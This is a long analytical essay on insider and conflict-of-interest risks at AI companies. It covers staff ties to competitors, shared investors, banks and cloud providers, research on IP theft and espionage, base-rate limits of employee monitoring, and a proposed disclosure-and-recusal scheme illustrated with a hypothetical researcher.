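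Side work is a more direct route, because good advice draws on everything the adviser knows. Suppose Ines spends two hours a month advising a start-up that trains small models, and its founder proposes the same data mixture that wasted a month of her employer's computing time. She can reveal the failure, keep quiet and let her client waste its money, or give a vague warning, which still leaks something. An advisory role in the same technical area as a person's main job is therefore hard to make safe, whereas teaching, or advising a hospital on software, rarely creates this problem.

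### Contractors and data suppliers

AI companies buy much of their training data, and many of their tests, from suppliers that employ large numbers of contractors. One such supplier is Mercor, whose fast growth "Relies on Biggest AI Companies", according to a headline in The Information. A breach at Mercor helped a group access Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

A supplier can learn a company's plans from its orders. If a company asks for 10,000 worked examples of tax returns, the supplier's managers know what its next model is supposed to be good at, and probably what the present one is bad at. When a competitor places a similar order a month later, the supplier will fill it faster and better because of what it learned from the first, even if nobody copies a file. It is difficult to separate the supplier's ordinary experience from the first client's secrets, and the supplier has a commercial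 incentive to treat more of what it learned as experience.

AI companies generally know that their suppliers also serve rivals, because suppliers advertise their customers. They are less likely to know which individuals work on both accounts, or whether a contractor who grades answers for one company also grades them for a rival. A contract can require the supplier to keep separate teams and to name their members.

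### Shared investors and directors

By September 2026, at least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook tally in *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Anthropic had roughly 300 investors and OpenAI roughly 230, so about a third of Anthropic's investors and two-fifths of OpenAI's had also invested in the other company.

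Venture capital firms used to regard investing in competing companies as a conflict of interest. Sequoia Capital once gave up its holding in the payments company Finix for this reason, a decision that Analytics India Magazine contrasts with its present investments in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia and Altimeter Capital, which had both backed OpenAI, expected to join Anthropic's financing round in February 2026. The AI companies needed more money than investors who backed only one of them could supply.

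The figure of 95 exaggerates how many investors know anything secret, because it includes some who bought shares second-hand from employees or early backers and may have learned little beyond the price. An investor with a seat on the board sees budgets, hiring plans and release dates, and can use them to influence a competitor without disclosing anything. For example, a fund manager who knows that one company's release has slipped might advise the other that there is no need to hurry.

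OpenAI asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back its competitors Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, according to The Information, but the request was not binding and carried no penalty. Sound Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, got permission from the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic before investing in Anthropic, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. This was a better approach because both companies then knew of the tie and could decide what to show the firm.

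Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, goes further than disclosure and bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. "Officer" here means someone the board elects or chooses. The ban applies only above certain size thresholds, which the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year, and it exempts pairs of corporations whose competing sales are small. The American antitrust agencies also take the view that an investment firm can break the rule by placing a different person on each board.

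Section 8 prohibits the tie itself, so nobody has to prove that information passed or that competition suffered. The ban is a precaution, not a judgement about the director's honesty, and it does little harm because a company can find another director, whereas Ines cannot so easily find another partner. The statute does not cover engineers, advisers or ordinary shareholders, and it would be a poor model for rules about their ties.

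### Banks and cloud providers

Banks know a lot about a company preparing to go public, including its finances, its risks and part of its roadmap. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the same two lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whereas the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft used different ones when they listed in 2019. In June 2026 the banks were forming separate teams for OpenAI and Anthropic to stop information passing between them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Asia Business Daily's *Surge of US AI IPOs... Wall Street Forms Separate Teams*. Staff who had overseen the listing of SpaceX, which also has an AI business, did not review OpenAI's or Anthropic's preliminary documents.

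Anthropic added its own restrictions, which *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Wang and Vinn, 2026) describes from interviews with people close to the listing. The company told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal. It also asked some senior bank officers to sign documents barring core team members from working with rivals, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for six months after the listing. At least one banker refused because it was hard to find people who could promise to stay away from Anthropic's competitors. Most of the banks received documents through a platform that recorded who opened each page and marked each copy with the reader's name.

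Leaks to the press still continued. Reuters published details of the draft prospectus nearly four weeks before it became public, and one person said the banks had found a way round the limit on staff. Even if all 22 banks had kept to four bankers each, 88 people would have been involved, not counting lawyers. The leaks show how little control a company has once dozens of outsiders need the same document. They do not show that separate teams are useless, since Wang and Vinn do not report that anything passed from Anthropic's bankers to OpenAI's.

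Cloud providers know less about a company's finances but more about its computing. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and have large contracts to supply them with cloud services or chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell both companies' models to their own customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Google also competes directly with both companies through Gemini.

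Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested around $8 billion in instalments since 2023, and that a filing in April 2026 put the value of its holding at about $74 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes, whereas a customer has to tell its supplier how much capacity it will need, and when, often years before announcing anything. Amazon therefore probably learns more about Anthropic's plans as a supplier than as an investor.

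SpaceX, which owns xAI, supplies Anthropic with computing capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web. Although encryption can keep SpaceX from reading Anthropic's data, the people who run the data center can still see how much power the chips draw, and a sudden sustained rise may mean that a large training run has begun. Anthropic should want to know which SpaceX staff see those figures, and whether any of them also work for xAI.

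### When an evaluator's housemate works at an AI company

Outside evaluators test models for AI companies, often before release, and many have friends or former colleagues on the staff. Suppose an evaluator called Priya shares a house with Sam. If Sam works for the company whose model she is testing, the worry is that bias will lead her to soften a finding that would embarrass his employer. If he works for a competitor, the worry is that she will leak what an unreleased model can do. These risks are easy to confuse, but a second reviewer helps only with the bias.

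A friendship could affect how long Priya keeps trying to draw out a dangerous ability and whether she describes a result as worrying or merely interesting. She may favour Sam's employer without noticing, and readers of her report cannot allow for a tie they do not know about.

However, the people competent to test frontier models mostly come from the same small circle as the people who build them, so excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would leave evaluators who were independent but not very good. Sam may have nothing to do with the model, and Priya's own reputation depends on being right. A stronger pressure comes from her organisation's reliance on AI companies for access to their models, which would exist even if she lived alone.

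Financial auditors have faced the same problem for much longer. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, an accounting firm loses its independence if a close relative of someone working on an audit has an accounting role at the client, or oversees its financial reporting. Close relatives include spouses and their equivalents, parents, children and siblings, but not housemates. The rule usefully depends on the relative's job as well as the relationship. By that standard, Sam's tie to Priya matters a good deal if he led the safety testing that Priya is checking, but hardly at all if he maintains the payroll software.

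Sharing a house is therefore reason enough for Priya to tell her employer about Sam, and perhaps to swap assignments with a colleague, but not for a reader to dismiss her report. Anyone who suspects bias can ask a second team to repeat the tests. If the scores agree, the friendship is no reason to doubt them, though it might still have affected how Priya worded her conclusions.

### Why a tie is a reason to ask

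To show that a secret leaked through a tie, an investigator must establish that the insider knew the secret, that it reached the other person, and that this person passed it on or used it. The tie itself shows only that the secret could easily have reached the other person. It is equally consistent with two people who never discuss work. An investigator who starts from the relationship will be tempted to treat every late night and deleted message as confirmation of a leak.

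Courts also require more than a connection. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, which had hired some former xAI staff. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI, even after revising its complaint, had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those hires. The ruling concerned what xAI had alleged against OpenAI, so it does not settle whether any individual took anything.

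An employer can ask an employee about a tie on less evidence than a court would require, because an honest answer does the employee little harm. It needs much stronger grounds to search someone's messages or suspend them. The question can also be narrow. Ines's manager needs to know that someone in her home works on computing infrastructure at a competitor, because that affects where she should take her calls. Questions about how long they have been together or whether they plan to marry are unnecessary.

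## Estimating who is likely to leak

A company that learns of 50 ties between its staff and its competitors will want to know which ties will lead to a leak. Researchers have described, in some detail, insiders who stole secrets, but nobody has shown that this research can identify such people in advance. It is more useful for identifying the situations in which thefts tend to happen, such as the weeks around a resignation.

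### Thefts of intellectual property

The best-known figures come from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) analysed 48 US prosecutions of insiders for deliberately stealing confidential information, and sorted them into two patterns. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. An "ambitious leader" recruits others to steal for a larger purpose, such as launching a competing product.

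| | Entitled independent (27 cases) | Ambitious leader (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Had helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Actively deceived the employer | 22% | 43% |

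Entitled independents tend to feel that the work belongs to them. Typically, someone puts years into a product, asks for a raise or a promotion, doesn't get it, accepts an offer from a competitor and copies the work before leaving. In 37% of these cases the thief had no particular plan for the material and took it in case it became useful. Few of them tried to hide the copying, possibly because they did not think of it as theft. An AI researcher might likewise keep a folder of old experimental results without thinking of it as theft, and a clear reminder of who owns the folder could be enough to prevent that.

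The ambitious leaders' thefts took more organising. A department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor, then sent in resignation letters for all of them over one weekend. AI researchers also sometimes change companies in groups, which is lawful in itself.

In one case that resembles an undisclosed tie between two companies, a woman looking for a job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant to send him her employer's information at first, but sent more and more as the friendship grew. Moore and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to back out of such an arrangement, partly because the first leak exposes them to blackmail. Small favours may therefore matter more than they seem to. If Ines answered one technical question for Tom, she would have something to hide and would find the next question harder to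 refuse.

Across both patterns, 56% of the thieves stole something within a month of leaving. The figure for all insider crimes in CERT's files, which include fraud and sabotage, was 9%. However, 29% of the thieves had started more than a month before they left, so a company that starts monitoring employees only when they resign will miss part of the theft. US prosecutors alleged that the Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets had begun copying files more than a year before he resigned.

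The allegations that Apple and OpenAI made in court in 2026 also concern people who had changed jobs. They fit the pattern but are weak evidence for it, because a lawsuit about hiring always involves people who moved.

### What spies had in common

The American government has studied Americans who spy against it for longer than anyone has studied people who steal company secrets. The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses this database to study 209 people, grouped by when they began.

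Money was the only or main motive for 44% of those who began spying before 1980, 63% of those who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. The shares who acted mainly from divided loyalties in the same periods were 22%, 18% and 35%. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. Perhaps the closest equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who believes that a competitor will handle the technology more responsibly. Pay rises would do little to prevent such a leak.

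The espionage cases give little support to the common argument that a secret relationship is dangerous mainly because someone could use it for blackmail. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later.

Coercion can defeat good controls. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written mainly for managers of nuclear facilities, describes a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Two-person approval for copying model weights would have the same weakness against a gang or state prepared to threaten families, and background checks on the two people would not help.

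Of 66 people in Herbig's data who began spying in 1990 or later, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, friends recruited eight and relatives recruited three. So about one in six came to espionage through a friend or relative. These figures can't show how often a friendship with a spy leads to spying, let alone how often a friendship with someone at a competitor does, because nobody has counted the friendships that led to nothing.

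Spies also pass on secrets from memory. For the same group, Herbig recorded 106 uses of various media to pass information, including 30 of electronic files and 15 of memory. Memory probably plays a larger part in leaks between AI companies, because the spies in this group mostly passed documents.

According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (2022), which draws on PERSEREC's research, all but one of more than 200 convicted spies apparently joined the government with no intention of betraying it. The exception was Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba.

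This could mean that people change after they are hired, or that screening kept out most of those who already meant harm. Both are probably true. A clean check on the day someone joins is weak evidence of what they will be like five years later. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Leonid Smirnov, who had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

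### The critical path

If people change after they are hired, it would help to know how. Shaw and Sellers (2015) offer the most widely used account in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. They describe four steps that tend to come before a hostile act:

1. The person has a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, a serious drinking problem or contacts with an adversary.
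2. A stressor adds pressure, for example a divorce, a debt or a bad performance review.
3. The person behaves in ways that worry others, perhaps by quarrelling with colleagues or breaking security rules.
4. The organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the problem or by making it worse.

The predispositions include family, romantic and professional relationships with people who have competing interests. Ines would be on the first step just because she lives with Tom. But Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do anything hostile, and that a good response from the employer can take someone off the path.

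The fourth step is the most useful part of the model because it concerns something the employer controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. He had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, and Herbig warns that offenders tend to justify themselves after they are caught, but the company could easily have treated him politely.

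According to Bunn and Sagan, organisations that think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere, and managers tend to trust people they like. AI companies that hire selectively and have a strong sense of mission seem especially prone to both mistakes.

In 1984, after Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, and two of them assassinated her. But the proposed precaution would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, and an AI company that restricted staff by nationality would likewise treat many loyal people as suspects. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to make sure that nobody has unchecked access, however well the managers know them.

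Organizations can also fail to act on obvious warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Bunn and Sagan explain that his official evaluations were all positive. The army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on, and whoever started the process of removing him would have faced a great deal of work. An AI company could have the same problem if one manager knows about a grievance, another knows about undeclared consulting, and neither has a reason to tell anyone.

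Researchers disagree about how much personality matters. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", whereas *Seven Science-Based Commandments* argues that Western research puts too much weight on personality and too little on workplaces. The second view fits the entitled independents better, since many of them sound like ordinary employees with a grievance and a job offer. It is also more useful, because a company can change how it handles a refused promotion but can do little about anyone's personality.

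### What these studies cannot show

All of these samples consist mainly of people who were caught. If employers check departing employees' computers more carefully than other employees', they will catch more thieves among those leaving, and the 56% figure will be too high an estimate of how often thefts happen around a departure. Clumsy thieves are probably overrepresented too.

Most of the studies also lack a comparison group of similar people who did not steal anything. For example, 44% of CERT's thieves had signed an agreement that the employer owned their work, but this doesn't show whether such agreements prevent theft unless we also know what share of all employees at those organisations had signed one. If 90% had, people who signed were much less likely to steal than people who had not, but if only 20% had, they were much more likely to.

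Stress may not distinguish leakers from loyal employees either. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders who gave secrets to a foreign government had first had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel. Most loyal employees would probably have one over a few years too. A third of the spies Herbig studied reportedly had trouble with debt, which may or may not be a higher share than among their colleagues.

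These cases also come from settings unlike AI companies. The spies mostly took government secrets, and the CERT cases, all from 2011 or earlier, include thefts of customer lists and product designs. Few of these people worked in an industry where competitors constantly try to hire one another's staff and a valuable secret can fit in a sentence. CERT also counted only intentional acts, so its figures exclude careless remarks at home. No comparable collection of cases from AI companies appears to exist.

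Moore and colleagues state that nobody can generalise from their findings with any confidence, and Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". An AI company can reasonably use the studies for ideas about what to look out for, but it should be suspicious of any product that uses them to score each employee.

### Why a good test still flags mostly innocent people

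The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait being tested for. When the base rate is very low, even a test that works well will mostly flag people who do not have the trait.

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom are leaking secrets. It buys software that flags 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the software will flag 2.4 of the three leakers and about 150 of the other 2,997 staff. Each person on the resulting list of about 152 names has roughly a 1.6% chance of being a leaker.

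The software "catches 80% of leakers", meaning that it flags 80% of the people who leak. People may mistake this figure for the chance that a flagged person is guilty. That chance also depends on false alarms, and because there are only three leakers, the 5% false-alarm rate applies to nearly everyone.

In 2003 the US National Research Council published a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a review of the evidence on lie detectors. The council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a fairly accurate polygraph. It showed what would happen if the examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, or to avoid flagging innocent employees.

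| | People tested | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's software | 3,000 | 2.4 of 3 | 150 | 0.6 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent | 10,000 | 2 of 10 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, the employer would have to investigate about 200 innocent people for every spy. With the second, it would investigate only 41 people in all, but eight of the ten spies would pass and might then be trusted more than before. The council also judged that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate for screening staff than for investigating a specific incident, so the real results would probably be worse. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed his polygraph tests.

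The figure of three leakers in 3,000 staff may be too high or too low, because nobody knows the base rate at AI companies. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* gives a rate of about one in 100,000 for American espionage, based on roughly 200 convicted spies among more than 20 million people who have held security clearances. At that rate, only about one in 33 companies with 3,000 staff would have a spy. The true rate must be higher than the conviction rate, and AI companies may be more attractive targets than the average government office. But even a rate 100 times higher would give just three leakers in 3,000 staff.

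If 300 of the 3,000 staff leaked something through carelessness in a year, and the software could spot them equally well, it would flag 240 of them along with 135 others, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be correct. But when one employee in ten has the same bad habit, training everybody is cheaper and fairer than hunting for individuals.

### Using warning signs without accusing people

If 98% of the people on a list are innocent, the company's first step should not harm the innocent. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* gives two examples of signs that are easy to misread. An employee who slurs their words and seems confused may be drunk, or may have diabetes and low blood sugar. Someone who tries to open files outside their own project may be stealing, or may just want to learn about the rest of the company. A manager can settle the second case by asking what the person was looking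 for.

Suppose Ines has been passed over for promotion, has started working odd hours and has opened another team's results. Her manager could explain why she wasn't promoted, ask how things are going and mention that the other team's files are restricted. Without accusing her of anything, the manager would be telling her the rule, in case she was just curious, and letting her know that someone had noticed, in case she was thinking of leaving with the files. Whether she should keep her access is a separate decision, and defence agencies use written criteria to make it.

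The team that follows up on warning signs should include a psychologist and someone from human resources as well as security staff, as *Seven Science-Based Commandments* recommends. The team should also quickly clear anyone whose behavior has an innocent explanation, because a flag that stays in someone's file for years can do as much damage as an accusation.

Combining signals helps a great deal if they are independent. Suppose the company runs a second, equally accurate test on the 152 people it has flagged. On average, 1.9 leakers and 7.5 innocent people will fail both tests, so about one in five of the people still flagged is a leaker, but the company now catches 64% of leakers instead of 80%.

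But signals are often less independent than they look. In the week before a release, engineers work late, download large files and become short-tempered because of the same deadline. If that deadline makes half of the innocent people on the first list fail the second test, about 77 names remain and only one in 40 is a leaker. Two signals from different sources, such as a colleague's concern and an unusual transfer in the logs, are stronger evidence than five from the same piece of software, provided the transfer isn't what prompted the colleague to speak up.

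A company can raise the base rate by testing only people in a situation where leaks are more common, such as leaving the company. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 staff leave in a year, and two of the three leakers are among them, an assumption based roughly on CERT's figures. If the company applies its original test only to those 300, it will flag about 17 people, including one or two leakers. The chance that a flag is right rises from one in 63 to about one in ten, and the company leaves the other 2,700 people alone. It will miss the leaker who stays, so the limits on everyone's access still matter. The company can also give all departing staff the same checks, which makes the checks much less insulting.

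Grievances deserve attention because an employer can often see what caused them and respond. In the CERT cases, dissatisfaction often followed a refused raise, promotion or transfer, or the threat of layoffs. After refusing a request, an employer can explain the decision, offer an appeal and make sure that the person's manager talks to them in the following weeks. These steps are worth taking even if they never prevent a leak, because they treat the person decently.

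Hidden outside work is the most specific of these situations. Someone who advises a competing start-up without telling their employer has a way to pass on information and a reason to conceal it. The employer can establish the facts without guessing at anyone's character. This too may have an innocent explanation, such as a badly written disclosure form.

Personal traits are much less useful. In CERT's cases, 92% of the thieves were men. If 2,400 of the company's 3,000 staff were men, watching all the men would put 2,400 people under suspicion to find about three leakers, and it would be discriminatory. Mental illness is a poor guide too. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that only about five in 100,000 people have a security clearance denied or revoked solely for psychological reasons, and warns that stigma discourages people from seeking treatment.

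Colleagues are often the first to notice a theft. In the CERT cases where Moore et al. could identify who discovered it, 72% of those people were employees in non-technical jobs. But people dislike reporting one another, and many fear that a colleague will lose their job over a misunderstanding. They have more reason to speak up if they have seen earlier reports lead to help or a quiet conversation. The company should ask them to report specific conduct, such as sending files to a private account, because asking for reports of anything odd will mostly bring in gossip about people's relationships.

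### Does monitoring create the disloyalty it looks for?

Many researchers would object that people who feel watched become less loyal, so a company that treats its staff as suspects may end up with more leakers than it started with. In the worked example, if the company interrogates all 150 innocent people on its list and one in 50 is angry enough to leak something as a result, it will create three new leakers while catching two or three existing ones. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but it does not seem implausibly high for people whose employer has wrongly accused them of theft.

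Some experimental evidence supports the objection. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) gave people in the United States tasks on which they could cheat and told some of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. The researchers attribute this to surveillance making people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated.

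Surveys support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* cites one in which 59% of burned-out employees followed security rules, compared with 80% of other employees. Burnout may lead people to ignore the rules, but burdensome rules may also contribute to burnout, and the survey cannot separate these effects. It also did not measure the effect of monitoring.

Monitoring does sometimes work. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior rather than because the restaurants replaced them. This is stronger evidence of how monitoring affects a real workplace over time than a laboratory task provides. But the software was designed to catch a few specific tricks with bills. A waiter who stops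 stealing can also earn more in tips by selling more food, while an AI researcher whose employer reads her messages gets nothing comparable in return.

The CERT cases also give some support to technical monitoring. Many of the thefts near a departure involved far larger downloads than the person usually made, which an employer can spot in logs before the person leaves.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if the effect of monitoring depends on its kind. Recording who copies model weights concerns the company's own property, applies to everyone with access and reveals almost nothing about their private lives. Scanning messages for signs of unhappiness, or tracking whom people spend their weekends with, reveals a great deal and would mostly catch people who are having a hard time. It would also give staff a good reason to move their complaints to private channels, where managers who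 might have helped will not hear them.

An AI company can therefore log access to its most valuable files with few ethical concerns, provided it tells staff what it records and who can see it. Before doing anything more intrusive, it should have a specific reason to suspect a particular person. A high score from software that is wrong 98% of the time does not count as such a reason.

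## Requiring disclosure and managing the conflicts disclosed

An AI company can learn about many ties by asking its staff, without monitoring anyone. Whether they answer honestly will depend on how clear the question is and on what happened to colleagues who answered before.

### Writing the rule

An AI company should name the ties it wants to know about, and the list can be short. IBM once had a vaguer policy. In *Rulon-Miller v. IBM Corp* (1984), the California appeal judge Rushing quotes a clause requiring that neither employees nor their immediate family have any significant investment in or "association" with competitors that might interfere "or be thought to interfere" with the employees' judgement. An employee could not tell from this whether dating a competitor's manager counted.

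| Tie | Report it if |
|---|---|
| Home or partner | Someone you live with, or your spouse or long-term partner, works for a listed competitor |
| Close family | Your parent, child or sibling does research or makes business decisions at a listed competitor |
| Money | You own shares in a private competitor, or more than $50,000 of shares in a public one |
| Outside work | You work, paid or unpaid, for another organisation that develops AI models or supplies data or tests to one |

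The company should share its list of competitors with staff, because they will disagree about whether a chip designer or a university spin-off counts as one. For a group such as SpaceX, the list should name only the AI business and the data centres, so that an engineer whose sister designs rockets there does not have to report the relationship.

These thresholds are judgement calls. Sharing a home probably matters most for careless leaks, so the table includes housemates as well as couples. It leaves out friendships, which are too numerous to record, and casual dating, because questions about it would be intrusive. The $50,000 figure is arbitrary. A company could reasonably choose zero for senior staff, though it should exempt index funds. The table also leaves out job interviews, because hardly anyone would report talks with a competitor if doing so told their employer that they might leave.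 The company should also state that staff need not report contact with regulators, lawyers or trade unions.

Everyone with access to restricted information, including executives, directors, contractors and advisers, should report outside work and financial ties. Questions about home and family are more personal, so the company needs a stronger reason to ask them. If 300 of its 3,000 staff can see model weights, unreleased results or the most valuable training methods, it can ask only those 300 about home and family.

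Staff should report their ties when they join, once a year after that, and within 30 days of a change such as a housemate's new job. They should report outside work before they start it, while they can still turn it down. The company should ask again when someone moves to a more sensitive project, since a tie that was irrelevant to their old job may matter in the new one.

To disclose her relationship with Tom, Ines should only have to say that she lives with someone who builds computing infrastructure at a particular competitor. Tom has not agreed to any of this, so her employer should not record his name or look him up. Her disclosure should go to a conflicts office of two or three people, perhaps in the legal department. Investigators should see it only when investigating a specific suspected leak. Recruiters should never see it, because they could use such disclosures to poach employees'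 partners from competitors. The office should delete the disclosure about a year after the relationship ends.

The conflicts office should reply within a week or so with a written decision, its reasons, a review date and a way to appeal. The company should promise in advance that having a tie, or reporting one, is never misconduct.

Companies should penalize only concealment. Someone who reports a housemate's new job two months late needs a reminder. If someone with access to weights lies when asked directly about a tie, the company has good grounds to remove that access, and perhaps to dismiss them, even if nothing leaked. When the rule is new, a 90-day amnesty would encourage people to disclose ties they never mentioned because nobody had asked. Ines and Tom would benefit from one.

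### Why the employee's manager should not decide

Virginia Rulon-Miller managed sales of typewriters and other office equipment for IBM in San Francisco. She was dating Matt Blum, who had left IBM in 1977 for a competitor, QYX. According to Rushing, her manager, Phillip Callahan, knew about the relationship when he promoted her in 1978 and told her he had no problem with it. In 1979 she received a $4,000 raise. A week later Callahan called the relationship a conflict of interest and gave her up to a week to choose between Blum and her job. The next day he told her he had made up her mind for her, and dismissed her.

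IBM said that Callahan had merely transferred her. A jury awarded her $300,000, and the appeal court upheld the award. Her job had not given her access to sensitive information that a competitor could use, and IBM conceded that there was no evidence she had helped QYX.

Callahan handled this unusually badly, but even careful managers are poorly placed to make such decisions. A manager who needs Ines to finish a training run has a reason to overlook her relationship with Tom, and one who wants her gone can use it as a pretext. Different managers will probably treat similar couples differently. A manager who has learned about Tom also cannot forget about him when Ines next asks for a promotion.

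There is some experimental evidence for that last danger. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people, in which advisers who disclosed a conflict were penalized even when their advice was good. Ines's colleagues could penalize her in a similar way, although her work is as good as it was before they heard about Tom.

Managers know best what their staff work on. The conflicts office can ask Ines's manager which projects and files her role involves, without explaining why, and then tell the manager about any restriction. Office staff who have ties to the competitor themselves should not handle the case. Executives should disclose their ties to a committee of the board, since a conflicts office will find it hard to restrict the people who set its budget. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also emphasises the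 need to involve third parties.

### Five responses, from mildest to most severe

Once the office knows about a tie, it should compare what the insider can see with the other person's job, then choose the mildest response that deals with the overlap.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nothing, until either person changes jobs | The insider knows little that the other person's employer could use |
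| Written reminder | The insider gets specific advice about calls, devices and conversation at home | The insider knows useful secrets, but losing them would do limited damage |
| Recusal | The insider stays out of particular meetings, decisions and documents | The two jobs overlap in one narrow area |
| Reassignment | The insider moves to another project at the same pay and level | The overlap covers most of the insider's work |
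| Removal of access | The insider can no longer see the weights or a whole compartment | A leak would be very damaging and milder steps would leave the risk too high |

The order can be wrong in particular cases. Losing access to weights is no hardship for someone who has not opened them in six months, but reassignment could force a researcher to abandon two years of work on an idea. The office should therefore ask the insider which change they would mind least.

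None of these responses can stop Ines from talking to Tom or make her forget what she knows. Recusal and reassignment reduce the risk gradually, as she stops learning new secrets and the ones she knows go out of date.

### What Ines's employer should do

Because Tom builds infrastructure rather than models, he could not use most of what Ines knows in his own job, though he could repeat it to colleagues who would use it. The main exception is her employer's plans for buying computing capacity, which would interest his team. A written reminder that covers the late calls at the kitchen table, along with a recusal from discussions about those purchases, would be about right. Ines would keep her project and not have to choose between her job and Tom.

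If Ines maintained the payroll software and had no access to research, she would not have to report Tom under this rule. If she mentioned him anyway, the office should record the tie and do nothing more.

Now suppose Ines and Tom both choose data mixtures. His team could use almost anything she let slip, and a recusal would exclude her from most of her work. If her employer has a comparable project, such as one on safety testing, it should offer her that. If it doesn't, I expect a company with ordinary, short-lived training secrets to rely on the reminder, because driving out a good researcher would probably hurt the company more than the occasional slip.

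Suppose instead that Ines can copy the weights of an unreleased model. Two-person approval and limits on outbound data should already prevent her from taking them alone, and they protect the weights far more than any decision about Tom could. The office should still ask whether she needs this access. If she uses it only twice a year, a colleague can do those tasks for her. She can keep it if she needs it every day, the technical controls are in place, and Tom's work has nothing to do with running the model.

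The hardest case is when Ines belongs to a small group that knows an idea likely to keep the company ahead for years, and Tom leads the competing team. The company should remove her from that group, even if it has no doubts about her honesty. It should protect her pay and seniority, and not tell colleagues why she moved. If Tom might move to different work instead, it would be fair to wait a few weeks, since the couple may have a strong preference about whose job changes.

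Tom's employer needs to know about the relationship too, mainly because it could receive secrets it does not want. If Tom describes Ines's data mixture in a meeting, his company may be sued. It should tell him not to bring to work anything he hears at home about her job. Each company can decide what to do based on its own employee's report, without contacting the other.

### Experiments on whether disclosure works

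Most experiments on disclosure concern biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed to the guesser, and about $24 when it was. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

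Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict because they feel the warning gives them moral permission to, or because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

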